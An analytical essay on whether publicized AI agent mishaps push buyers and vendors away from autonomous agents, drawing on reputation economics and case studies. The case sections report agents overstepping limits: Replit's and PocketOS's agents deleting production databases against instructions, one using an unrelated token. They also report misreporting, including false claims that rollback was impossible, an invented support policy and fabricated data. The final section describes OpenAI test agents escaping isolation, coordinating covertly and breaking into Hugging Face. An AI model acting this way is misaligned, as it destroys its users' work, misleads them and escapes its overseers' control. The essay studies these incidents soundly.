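# Publicized AI agent failures and their effect on demand

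## How bad publicity is supposed to limit autonomous agents

One common view is that publicized failures, such as an AI agent deleting a database or promising a refund that does not exist, lead buyers to choose agents that do less on their own. Vendors of tightly restricted agents would then win customers from vendors of more autonomous ones.

If bad publicity reduces demand for agents that run with broad goals and little supervision, it slows their spread without a new law or any agreement among competitors. Otherwise, some people are counting on a limit that does not exist. Bad news might also lead vendors to build better safeguards, and buyers might then give agents more freedom than before.

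### Agents, autonomy and the parties involved

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as running commands on a company's servers or answering its customers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists modifying code, managing databases and coordinating long workflows among agents' current uses. It points out that autonomy makes agents useful and also makes their failures damaging.

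Autonomy means how much an agent may do without a person approving each step. A company with a slow database could use an agent at any of four degrees:

- The agent suggests a fix, and an engineer decides whether to type it in.
- The agent prepares the command and runs it only after the engineer approves.
- The agent works alone on a set task, say making one report load in under two seconds, and then stops.
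- The agent pursues a broad goal, such as keeping the whole system fast and cheap, with wide permissions and no fixed stopping point. This is open-ended autonomy.

Levels of autonomy are hard to separate in practice. An engineer who approves two hundred commands a day without reading them is, in effect, letting the agent act alone. Permissions also matter, because an agent working unsupervised on a copy of the data can do less damage than one with access to the live system. Many products let customers change the degree of autonomy in a settings menu, so a buyer can reduce it without changing vendors.

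The model developer trains the underlying AI model. The vendor sells the agent product, which may run on another company's model. The deployer puts the agent to work, and the buyer pays for it and decides how much autonomy it gets. For example, Replit is the vendor of a coding agent that deleted a production database, and Air Canada was the deployer of a chatbot that misinformed a passenger about a refund. One company often fills several roles. OpenAI trains models and also sells agents that run on them, and a firm that buys a customer-service agent usually deploys it too. A mishap is a failure in which an agent acts against what its user or owner wanted and causes harm or cost. The person who suffers from it may hold none of these roles.

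### The argument that competition favours freer agents

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes the opposite prediction in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. AI agents vary in their goals and abilities, developers build new versions out of old ones and copy their rivals, and some agents attract more users than others.

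Hendrycks illustrates which traits selection might favor in AI systems with a story that he labels hypothetical and far from certain. People at a firm first check an AI system's output carefully. After months or years without needing to correct it, the firm drops the checks to save money. It then gives the system vaguer tasks. For example, a company whose system has written targeted advertisements from detailed briefs for a year finds it more efficient to simply ask for a new campaign. Because broader goals require broader means, the system may get access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Firms that delegate less lose ground to their competitors. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the core argument that competition among developers will determine which traits become common.

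This account depends on a quiet period, during which the firm removes oversight because nothing has gone wrong. A mishap ends that period, and a widely reported mishap might end it at thousands of firms at once. Bad publicity would therefore interrupt the process at the step where autonomy grows.

Hendrycks expects agents with weaker constraints to outperform stricter ones because they have more options, including breaking a rule when nobody will catch them. He also notes that a product can spread by merely appearing useful. If so, bad publicity would penalize visible failures but not hidden ones, and it might even help the agents whose failures are hardest to see.

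### The reply that buyers do the selecting

In the market for agents, people select which ones spread. Hendrycks accepts this description, writing that products with more demand spread further and faster. The disagreement is about what buyers will want.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor acknowledge that people will be constantly tempted to let AI systems carry out larger tasks from end to end, since every handover to a person takes time. But longer unsupervised tasks are harder to follow and control, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the resulting risks to act as a "natural check" on how much control people give up. They predict that this check will come mainly from market forces: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

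Read literally, Narayanan and Kapoor's reply implies that agents will be better controlled, but leaves open whether they will be less autonomous. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of requiring a person to approve every action. They think this either leads the person to approve actions without checking them or makes the product lose out to a less safe one. They prefer audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, access limited to what the task needs, and actions that people can reverse. An agent with all of these could still run for days on a broad goal.

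Their mechanism also differs from reputational feedback, in which news of a mishap changes what buyers purchase and therefore what vendors offer. A firm whose agent keeps making expensive errors will restrict it even if the errors are never reported. Publicity would have to influence firms that have had no such errors, which it can do only if they treat another firm's mishap as information about their own risk.

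Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the market alone is enough. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists industries, including meatpacking, steamboats and mining, in which firms competed by cutting safety because the harm fell on other people. Consumers find it hard to judge how safe a product is, so the essay calls for regulation where the market falls short. Its main modern example of safety helping firms compete is self-driving cars, and even there Narayanan and Kapoor say Cruise fell behind in large part because a regulator revoked its licence.

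They have since revised part of the argument. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) mostly restated that risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives individuals and organisations many points at which to intervene. They conceded in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong. The revision came in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, before any buyer is involved. They describe the public reaction as fierce relative to the harm, and call it an open question whether companies will meaningfully change their behaviour.

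This seems like a significant concession. By their account, known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, and OpenAI did not use them. A model developer knows far more about its agents than a customer does. If the prospect of an expensive and embarrassing failure did not make OpenAI take known precautions, reading about such failures may not make buyers more careful.

SE Gyges (2026) is more confident, arguing in the newsletter essay *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that a single big incident in July 2026 was enough to make companies monitor their AI. Gyges's evidence is that no other big incident has happened since, but four months is a short time to judge from. Even if Gyges is right about supervision, a company can supervise its agents more closely while giving them more to do.

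### Two ways for average autonomy to change

Hendrycks supports his three conditions with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary theory that contains no biology and tracks how a trait changes in a population. It is useful here because it separates what buyers do from what vendors do. Let $z$ be the autonomy of a product on some numerical scale, and let $w$ be the factor by which its number of users grows over some period. The change in average autonomy across all users is then

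$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $\Delta z$ is the change in a product's autonomy from one version to the next, and bars and $\mathrm{E}$ denote averages across the market at the start of the period. The covariance term captures buyers moving between products, and it is negative when less autonomous products grow faster. The other term captures vendors altering the products they already sell.

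Suppose two agents, with invented autonomy scores of 2 and 4, each have half of a market of constant size. After a run of bad news, some buyers switch and the agent that scores 2 has 60% of users, which lowers the average score from 3 to 2.8. Over the same period, both vendors ship a release that adds half a point of autonomy, so the average ends at 3.3. Although buyers moved toward the less autonomous agent, the average user has a more autonomous agent than before.

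Selection against autonomy, as meant here, requires that less autonomous agents gain share because they are less autonomous. A negative covariance is not enough to show this, because the bounded agent might have gained users by being cheaper or because its vendor had better salespeople.

### From mishap to vendor response

Reputational feedback has six steps. An agent causes a mishap, the mishap gets publicity, people assign blame, they change their beliefs, they change what they buy, and the vendor responds. The mishap might be that a retailer's agent, with permission to tidy up old files, deletes the order history.

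The mishap becomes public only if someone tells outsiders, and the retailer has good reasons to keep quiet. People who hear the story then assign blame, perhaps to the freedom the agent had, the vendor, the model developer, or the retailer for giving an agent access to live data with no backup. Another retailer that reads the coverage may decide that such a loss is more likely in its own business than it had thought. This change of belief can lead to a change of purchase. The second retailer might cancel its contract, pick a more restricted product, turn on approvals in the agent it already has, or put off a planned expansion. Finally, the vendor responds, perhaps by lowering the default level of autonomy, or by adding automatic backups and leaving autonomy unchanged.

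The effect can weaken at each of the five transitions between steps. If each transition passed on half of the effect, about 3% of it would reach the product. That estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because publicity can also strengthen the effect. A single story may reach more buyers than an agent could ever harm directly.

A vendor that expects trouble may also change its product before it loses any customers, so a new safeguard after a scandal is not by itself evidence that buyers changed what they purchased. Sales figures also don't capture every reaction, since a customer may keep paying the same price but give the agent less autonomy by requiring approval for its actions.

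### Strength, durability, speed and aim

Bad publicity can turn the market away from open-ended autonomy only if it reduces demand for autonomy itself, and does so strongly enough, quickly enough and for long enough.

Strength is the size of the change in what buyers purchase and vendors offer, set against the pull of what autonomy saves them. A simple model of the buyer helps. Removing approvals saves an amount $S$ per year and raises the yearly chance of a serious mishap by $\Delta p$, and such a mishap costs $L$. A buyer who cares only about expected cost removes approvals whenever

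$$S > \Delta p \times L$$

With $S$ at \$200,000 and $L$ at \$2 million, the buyer removes approvals as long as it believes the added risk is below 10% a year. News that raises its estimate from 1% to 5% does not change what it buys, because 5% is still below that threshold. For a buyer with \$10 million at stake, the threshold is 2%, so the same news would lead it to keep approvals. Surveys showing that buyers are more worried therefore do not establish that any of them buy differently, and any shift will probably appear first among those with the most to lose.

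The model leaves out harm to outsiders, which a buyer may never have to pay for. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes product accidents, which hurt a firm's own customers, from non-product accidents, which hurt other people. Trout finds that market forces give firms a reason, beyond legal liability, to guard against product accidents and small risks, but too little reason to guard against catastrophic non-product accidents. (Trout works for a company that insures AI and favours a larger role for insurers in the article, though the company did not fund it.) If this carries over to agents, reputational feedback should be strongest when an agent loses its customer's data and weakest when it does great damage to a third party.

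Durability is how long the change lasts. A buyer who turns on approvals the week of a scandal and turns them off two months later has delayed the growth of autonomy by two months.

Speed is how long the six steps take compared with how fast the products change. If a firm reviews its software contracts once a year and its vendor ships a new version every few months, the firm will be judging a product several versions newer than the one that failed. On the other hand, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* observes that new AI capabilities now reach users immediately, so people constantly have to decide whether to adopt them. This gives buyers many chances to decline while they are worried, but also to accept once they stop worrying.

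People most easily overlook the condition of aim, since a penalty can be severe, lasting and quick without discouraging autonomy. If buyers blame one vendor, they move to a rival whose agent has the same freedom. If they blame a missing backup, they ask for backups. They might also blame AI agents in general and cut back even on tools that only make suggestions, which hurts careful vendors along with careless ones. Trout raises a version of this problem for AI developers, whose collective reputation would suffer from one company's disaster, much as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island hurt the whole American nuclear industry. A vendor that shares its reputation with all its rivals gets only part of the benefit of its own restraint.

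There is some reason to think that well-informed buyers would see an agent's failure as a problem with agents in general, not just with its vendor. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that the leading developers' models had similar overall reliability scores. The score covers consistency, robustness and predictability but not the severity of harmful errors. If products built on these models are also similar in reliability, changing vendor does little to prevent another failure, and the buyer has to reduce the agent's autonomy or improve its safeguards.

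The closest example of reputational feedback in Hendrycks's own paper is Internet Explorer, which became known as slow, unstable and insecure. People stopped using it even though Microsoft's monopoly had given it a large advantage, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. The penalty was about as strong and lasting as a market can impose, but it was poorly targeted, because users moved to Chrome, a browser with more features.

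## When a seller's reputation disciplines what it sells

Internet Explorer lost its users only after it had become a poor product. The prospect of losing customers can limit how autonomous agents become only if it influences vendors earlier, while they are still deciding what to sell. In the early 1980s, economists worked out the conditions under which this happens for ordinary consumer goods.

### Future profit against a one-time gain

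In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) imagine a market in which no court enforces promises. Buyers can't check quality before they pay, so a firm can sell a cheaply made product at full price and keep the difference. Klein and Leffler also assume that buyers know which firm made what, tell one another everything at no cost, and never forget. A firm that cheats one customer loses all of them the next time they shop, and it can't return under a new name.

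Even these buyers can't keep the firm honest if competition has pushed the price down to cost. An honest firm then earns no extra profit on future sales, so it gives up nothing by losing them. Buyers who understand this refuse to pay for high quality. High quality survives only if its price stays far enough above cost to give the firm future profits to protect, which Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money" from consumers. Spending the firm can't recover, such as advertising, also helps, because the firm loses the benefit of that spending if its customers leave.

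Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, likewise finds that good products must sell above cost, or sellers will cut quality before buyers catch on. The condition is easiest to read in his working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980). In slightly different notation, a seller maintains quality when

$$\frac{1+r}{r}\,(p - c_H) \;\ge\; p - c_L$$

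Here $p$ is the price of a high-quality product, $c_H$ is the cost of making it, and $c_L$ is the cost of making the worst version the seller could pass off as good. The interest rate over one period is $r$, where a period is the time buyers take to learn the quality of what they bought. The left side is the present value of earning the honest profit in every period from now on. The right side is the profit from cheating once and leaving the market. Rearranging gives the smallest profit per unit that keeps the seller honest:

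$$p - c_H \;\ge\; r\,(c_H - c_L)$$

Suppose a good product costs \$80 to make, a bad one costs \$50, and $r$ is 5%. A profit of \$1.50 per unit is then enough to keep the seller honest. But Shapiro shows that long delays in detecting quality, hard-to-detect flaws and buyers who are slow to change their minds have the same effect as a higher $r$. If buyers have only a one-in-ten chance of discovering the true quality each period, the required profit rises to \$15. A seller earning \$5 per unit would then cheat, though it would have stayed honest if buyers learned quickly.

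Buyers must therefore observe failures, remember them and be able to go elsewhere. Failures of AI agents are hard to observe because serious mishaps may be rare. A company whose agent has run for six months without destroying anything can't easily tell whether the agent is safe or the company has been lucky. Reputation is still useful, though. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, considers buyers who judge quality imperfectly even after using a product, and finds that better firms still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. But the reward comes late, which is why Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concludes that reputation can work only imperfectly.

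Reputation also disciplines a seller only if the seller expects to keep selling. If everyone knows when a firm will make its last sale, no profit margin can keep it honest on that sale. Klein and Leffler point out that buyers will then pay only for minimum quality in the last period, which makes the period before it effectively the last, and so on back to the first. Reputation can still work if nobody knows the end date. But a startup that will run out of money next year unless it grows has little reason to care about sales five years away. Trout suspects that many AI startups are in roughly this position, because falling behind competitors threatens their survival more visibly than a rare disaster does.

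These models need adjusting for agents because many buyers want autonomy, whereas nobody buying a washing machine wants a cheap motor. Buyers can read about an agent's autonomy in the product description, but they can't check how safely the agent will use it. A vendor's reputation therefore suffers if its agent is riskier than promised, but not merely because the agent is more autonomous.

### When sellers share the blame

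When buyers can't tell which firm sold them poor quality, Klein and Leffler note, every firm in the industry loses future sales. Suppose buyers can't tell five equally large vendors apart, and a mishap caused by one of them costs the five a combined \$50 million in sales. The vendor responsible loses only \$10 million, so it would skip a \$15 million precaution that was sure to prevent the mishap, even though the precaution would save the industry \$50 million. All five vendors face this incentive, so all take too little care.

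Buyers usually know some of a seller's record but not all of it. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993 working paper, published in a journal in 1996), Tirole argues that buyers fill the gap with what they know about the seller's group. No member would have a reason to protect the group's reputation if individual records were completely hidden, and that reputation wouldn't matter if the records were completely visible.

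Tirole's main example is corruption. An employer offers a worker either a valuable task that dishonesty would ruin or a less valuable one where dishonesty does less damage. Some workers never cheat, some always do, and opportunists weigh the gain from cheating against the better work they might lose later. Tirole finds that a single bad period can make corruption permanent if the group's membership changes slowly enough. Workers who cheated have spoiled records, so they have less to lose by cheating again. Employers can't distinguish newcomers from these workers and distrust them too, so honesty earns newcomers little and they also cheat. A brief crackdown doesn't reverse the process, although Tirole presents this asymmetry as an example, not a general result.

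A company choosing how much autonomy to give an agent faces a decision like that of the employer in Tirole's model. If publicized mishaps make buyers suspicious of every vendor, buyers may restrict all agents to less sensitive work. Vendors would then have less reason to make their agents safer, since a safer agent would still get only the restricted work. The comparison is loose because Tirole's workers cannot prove their honesty, whereas a vendor can publish test results or offer a trial on a copy of the customer's data.

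How much a vendor suffers from its rivals' mistakes therefore depends on what buyers can see, and Trout thinks this differs between consumers and businesses. Consumers can judge everyday reliability fairly well, because public benchmarks track how often models make things up and reviewers document how reliably they write code. Trout makes exceptions for data collection and for chatbots that gradually reinforce a user's delusions. Businesses have a harder task, because a large deployment can have far-reaching consequences that are difficult to foresee. The models are also complex, their training data is opaque, and they change quickly.

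If Trout is right, the buyers most likely to connect an agent to important systems also most need to rely on the industry's general reputation. However, the article bases this contrast on commentators' arguments and doesn't measure what either group knows. A large company can also afford tests that no consumer would run. Insurers could help smaller companies by checking products before covering them. By late 2025, several firms, including Trout's employer, had begun selling such cover, but only for customers' small and medium losses.

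For rare disasters, Trout expects shared reputation to reduce care considerably. The main comparison is again with nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, American plant owners began to police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, circulates best practices and gives operators report cards. Its inspections now affect the premiums that plants pay to the industry's mutual insurer. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but it had the backing of a federal regulator that could revoke licences. Trout says the Frontier Model Forum, the nearest equivalent among AI developers, has "a very long way to go".

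Competition makes the problem worse. In the economic literature that Trout reviews, reputation is less effective at disciplining firms as their number grows or their products become more alike, whether or not they share a reputation. This fits the earlier models, since a vendor with thin profits has less to lose when its customers leave. Buyers of agents could therefore have plenty of alternatives while reputation still disciplines vendors poorly.

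### The penalty for extra autonomy

A vendor deciding whether to offer more autonomy also compares a gain with a possible loss of future sales. Let $R$ be the revenue per year that the extra autonomy would add. It pays to offer it when

$$R > q \times v \times a \times L \times D$$

- $q$ is the added yearly chance of a serious mishap.
- $v$ is the chance that the mishap becomes public.
- $a$ is the share of the blame that reaches the vendor, as opposed to the deployer, the model developer or the industry as a whole.
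- $L$ is the revenue the vendor would lose per year while the damage lasts if it got all the blame. (In the earlier inequality for buyers, $L$ was the buyer's own loss.)
- $D$ is how long the damage lasts, in years.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose extra autonomy adds \$20 million a year. Let $q$, $v$ and $a$ each be 0.5, $L$ be \$10 million and $D$ be half a year. The expected penalty is

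$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times \$10\text{ million} \times 0.5 = \$0.625\text{ million}$$

The penalty would have to be 32 times larger to change the vendor's decision. More press coverage alone could not raise it that much. Even if the mishap were certain to happen and become public, and the vendor got all the blame, the penalty would be \$5 million, a quarter of the added revenue. At the original odds, a mishap blamed entirely on the vendor would have to cost it \$160 million, for instance \$80 million a year for two years.

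The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If the extra autonomy added only \$500,000 a year, the same penalty would deter the vendor from offering it. This could happen if an agent already does most of what customers want and more autonomy is worth little to them.

A penalty too small to stop the vendor from adding autonomy may still be large enough to make safeguards worthwhile. In the \$20 million example, a safeguard that halved $q$ would save the vendor about \$312,000 a year in expected penalties. If automatic backups did this for \$200,000, the vendor would add both the backups and the extra autonomy. A modest reputational penalty therefore leads vendors to make agents safer rather than less autonomous, at least when effective safeguards are cheap.

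Multiplying averages probably understates the penalty, because the worst mishaps tend to attract the most attention. Suppose half of all serious mishaps are mild, with a 10% chance of becoming public and \$1 million of revenue at stake. The other half are severe, with a 90% chance of becoming public and \$9 million at stake. The averages are the same as before, 50% and \$5 million, but the expected penalty rises from \$0.625 million to \$1.025 million. Even with this correction, the penalty in the example is about a twentieth of the gain.

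The formula also treats a dollar of added revenue as equal to a dollar of lost revenue. If the more autonomous agent has high computing costs, its added profit may be much smaller than $R$. Lawsuits, refunds and engineers' time on repairs add to the cost of lost sales. A vendor with little cash might also go bankrupt during a bad half-year that a larger one would survive, so the same expected loss should worry it more. But a vendor that refuses to offer autonomy may lose existing customers to rivals that do, so $R$ should include the revenue it would keep by matching them.

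Fast growth affects the penalty in two opposing ways. It makes future sales more valuable, and Klein and Leffler find that a firm expecting growth needs a smaller profit margin to stay honest. But growth also lowers the share of buyers who remember an old failure. Klein and Leffler note that cheating becomes more profitable when uninformed buyers keep arriving or when buyers forget. In the formula, growth raises $L$ but may shorten $D$, because revenue from newcomers who never heard of the failure replaces what the vendor lost.

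Which effect is stronger depends on whether new customers learn about old mishaps. Take a vendor with \$100 million in yearly revenue that doubles each year by adding customers. Suppose a mishap drives away 10% of the customers who know about it, including would-be new customers. Without the mishap, yearly revenue would reach \$400 million after two years. If every new customer has heard about the mishap, the vendor loses \$40 million that year. If only the original customers know, it loses \$10 million, or 2.5% of its revenue. Old news stories are easy to find online, but a new customer has to look for them.

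### Harm to people who aren't customers

In all of these models, the buyer who punishes the seller is the one who received the bad product. If an agent damages a stranger's systems while doing exactly what its buyer wanted, the buyer has little reason to leave. The vendor's $L$ could then be close to zero even when the mishap is certain to become public and everyone blames the vendor.

Trout's examples of catastrophic accidents involve different kinds of victims. In one, a company uses another firm's coding agent, which introduces a bug into an important technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. The company that bought the agent has an obvious reason to switch to another seller. In another, a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. No customer is using the model, and the victims have no contract to cancel.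 The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation, was closer to the second example.

Buyers may still react to harm done to others. They might take it as evidence that the agent could damage their own systems, or worry that someone will sue them for what it does. In both cases they are responding to a risk to themselves, so their reaction reflects the outsider's loss only to the extent that the two risks coincide. Some buyers will also leave because they object morally. The models don't rule this out, but they give no reason to expect the loss of these buyers to match the size of the harm.

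Vendors have more reason to work on some kinds of safety than others. An AI system that invents company policies annoys customers every week, so a developer that fixes the problem gains sales. Trout argues that preventing a rare disaster brings no comparable advantage, since buyers can't see that it would otherwise have happened. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" when the question's examples included frequent, less serious problems such as biased decisions. The survey is suggestive at best because it measured experts' opinions, not what developers spend.

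Trout attributes the nuclear industry's losses after Three Mile Island to a backlash from the public and regulators, not to electricity customers changing suppliers. For an agent that mainly endangers outsiders to cause its seller similar losses, it would have to provoke the same kind of opposition from people who never bought it.

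## What happened in the best-known mishaps

The best-known mishaps mostly hurt the company using the agent or that company's customers. The exception is the break-in at Hugging Face, which had no part in the test the agents were taking. Early accounts of these cases contained errors, some of them because users and reporters repeated an agent's incorrect statements about its own conduct.

### Wrong answers to customers

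Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the lower fare by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was false, and the reply linked to a page on which Air Canada ruled out claims after the trip.

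Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and learned that each flight would cost about C\$380 at the reduced rate. There is no evidence that the employee on the phone explained when to apply. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the refund on 17 November, and then spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

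The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected each of the airline's defences. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The well-known phrase "separate legal entity" is therefore his interpretation of a defence the airline never explained. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline's last argument relied on contract terms that it did not submit.

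Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C\$812.02, made up of C\$650.88 in damages, C\$36.14 in interest and C\$125 in tribunal fees. Some news reports, including one by CTV News, gave only the damages. Rivers also seems to have made two addition errors, one in the total Moffatt paid and one in the reduced price of the outbound flight. The damages should have been C\$670.88 by his own figures for fares and taxes.

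The law firm Manatt's *AI Gone Wild* says the chatbot fabricated the refund policy. Rivers did not say this, and noted that Air Canada had provided no information about what kind of system its chatbot was. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been a simpler program repeating text that someone at the airline had written badly or failed to update. The chatbot also took no action beyond answering. The case is therefore weak evidence about the AI agents that companies buy now, though it is good evidence that a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers.

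In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed customer support and got a reply from "Sam", who wrote that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. Sam was an AI support bot, and Fortune reported that it had made up the policy.

The user had no reason to suspect this and posted about the reply on Reddit. According to an Ars Technica story reposted by CCStartup (2025), other users took the post as official confirmation that the rules had changed. The change would have been a serious loss for programmers who move between a desktop and a laptop all day, and Fortune reported a wave of cancellations. The bot had not logged anyone out, but its false explanation was easy to believe because the fault was real.

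Cursor could correct the false policy with one public statement, and Air Canada could have corrected its mistake with a refund. Both errors lasted as long as they did because customers could not tell that the rules were invented.

### Replit and the SaaStr database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders. In July 2025 he spent more than 100 hours building an app with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs code from instructions in ordinary language. The app was meant to be a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a press article reposted under the title *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

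The agent had direct access to the production database, which holds an app's live data. Replit apps at the time used a single database for both testing and live use. SaaStr later acknowledged that nobody there had realized this. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but the freeze was only an instruction in his conversation with the agent, and Replit had no setting to enforce it.

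The agent deleted the database anyway, including records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. This most likely happened on Thursday 17 July, because Lemkin's post announcing the loss on Friday 18 July described the previous day and put the deletion at the end of that day's work. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* dates these events to the Friday.

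When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier checkpoint, was impossible. According to Neon, whose database technology powers the feature, Replit restores the code and the data from the same moment so that they still match. Lemkin tried a rollback and had his data back by 19 July. The Stack pointed out that Replit had described the feature in its quick-start guide, but chief executive Amjad Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. The data was missing for about two days at most, and part of the delay came from Lemkin believing the agent.

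Many retellings made the story worse than it was. Gizmodo's headline referred to a deleted codebase, though the agent had deleted data. Fortune (2025) and others quoted the agent's statement that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", but Lemkin had been working with it for nine days. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw empty query results. That may fairly describe what set off the deletion, but the agent wrote it only after Lemkin demanded an explanation, and around the same time the agent was wrong about the rollback.

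The cover-up story needs the most correction. SFist (2025) relayed Lemkin's claim that the agent fabricated reports and user data to hide the deletion, and SaaStr's own account also says the agent tried to conceal what it had done. Lemkin's posts from the time suggest a different order. In TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, his complaint about fake data and fake reports comes before the deletion and concerns bugs in the app. Only the false statement about the rollback clearly came after the deletion.

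Inventing data was still a serious failure. Lemkin said the agent filled a 4,000-record database with fictional people, and that he told it eleven times in capital letters "not to do this". SaaStr links the eleven warnings to the code freeze, whereas The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes them right after mentioning the fictional records. Either way, repeating the instruction did not make the agent follow it. The Register also reported that the agent broke the freeze again on 20 July, seconds after Lemkin posted that such a freeze could not be enforced.

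The Stack was more sceptical of Lemkin than most outlets were. It argued that "production" was too grand a word for a project built so quickly, and noted that he never published his exact prompts. Most of the public record comes from his posts and screenshots, but Masad confirmed the central fact, that Replit's agent had deleted live data while working on development, and called it unacceptable.

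### PocketOS and its missing three months

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was running Cursor's agent on Claude Opus 4.6, which he described as Anthropic's most capable model then on general sale. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers test changes before customers see them.

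In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes how an agent deleted PocketOS's production database. In this account, the agent ran into login details that didn't match and decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It needed an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request, and the database was gone nine seconds later.

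The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane published his account on Saturday 25 April, writing that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", and he called 23 April the day before the incident. Mason Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that it happened on Saturday. Leib also described Cursor as Railway's product, though they are from separate companies.

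Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete storage. He wrote that every Railway token gave full control. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disagreed in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, listing tokens that cover only one workspace or one project. He conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens had made the broadest one the easiest to get. Both can be partly right, since Railway's project tokens limit where a program can act, while Crane also wanted to limit which operations it could perform.

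As at SaaStr, written rules didn't stop the agent. When Crane questioned it, the agent quoted an instruction never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume through Railway isn't a git command, so the deletion broke the rule's intent but not its wording. The agent also quoted an instruction never to guess, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. Crane also listed earlier failures by Cursor's agent. In one, from December 2025, a user told the agent to run nothing and it ran more commands anyway. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug.

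On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies that used PocketOS had no record of their bookings. Railway kept PocketOS's ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, so the backups seemed to have disappeared too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

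The early reports were too pessimistic. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported months of data wiped out and a 30-hour outage. The 30 hours in Crane's post were the time he had spent waiting for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. His customers were already working again by then, though with large gaps in their records. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Crane announced on Sunday that the data was back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* described the restoration as apparently complete. Abdelwahab also wrote that PocketOS had "all their data".

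Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after he connected with Crane. If so, the data was recoverable all along, and most of the two-day loss came from the time it took to get the right people at Railway to act. Customers already had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but deletions requested by programs took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to those requests.

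### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models on its own systems. The agents ran with reduced safeguards and were supposed to solve set problems inside an environment with no internet access. They got around the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, then into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI was selling at the time.

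Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. They found that agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board. By METR's count, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Unlike failures in which one coding agent chooses one bad command, this one involved many agents working together for days towards a result that their operator didn't want.

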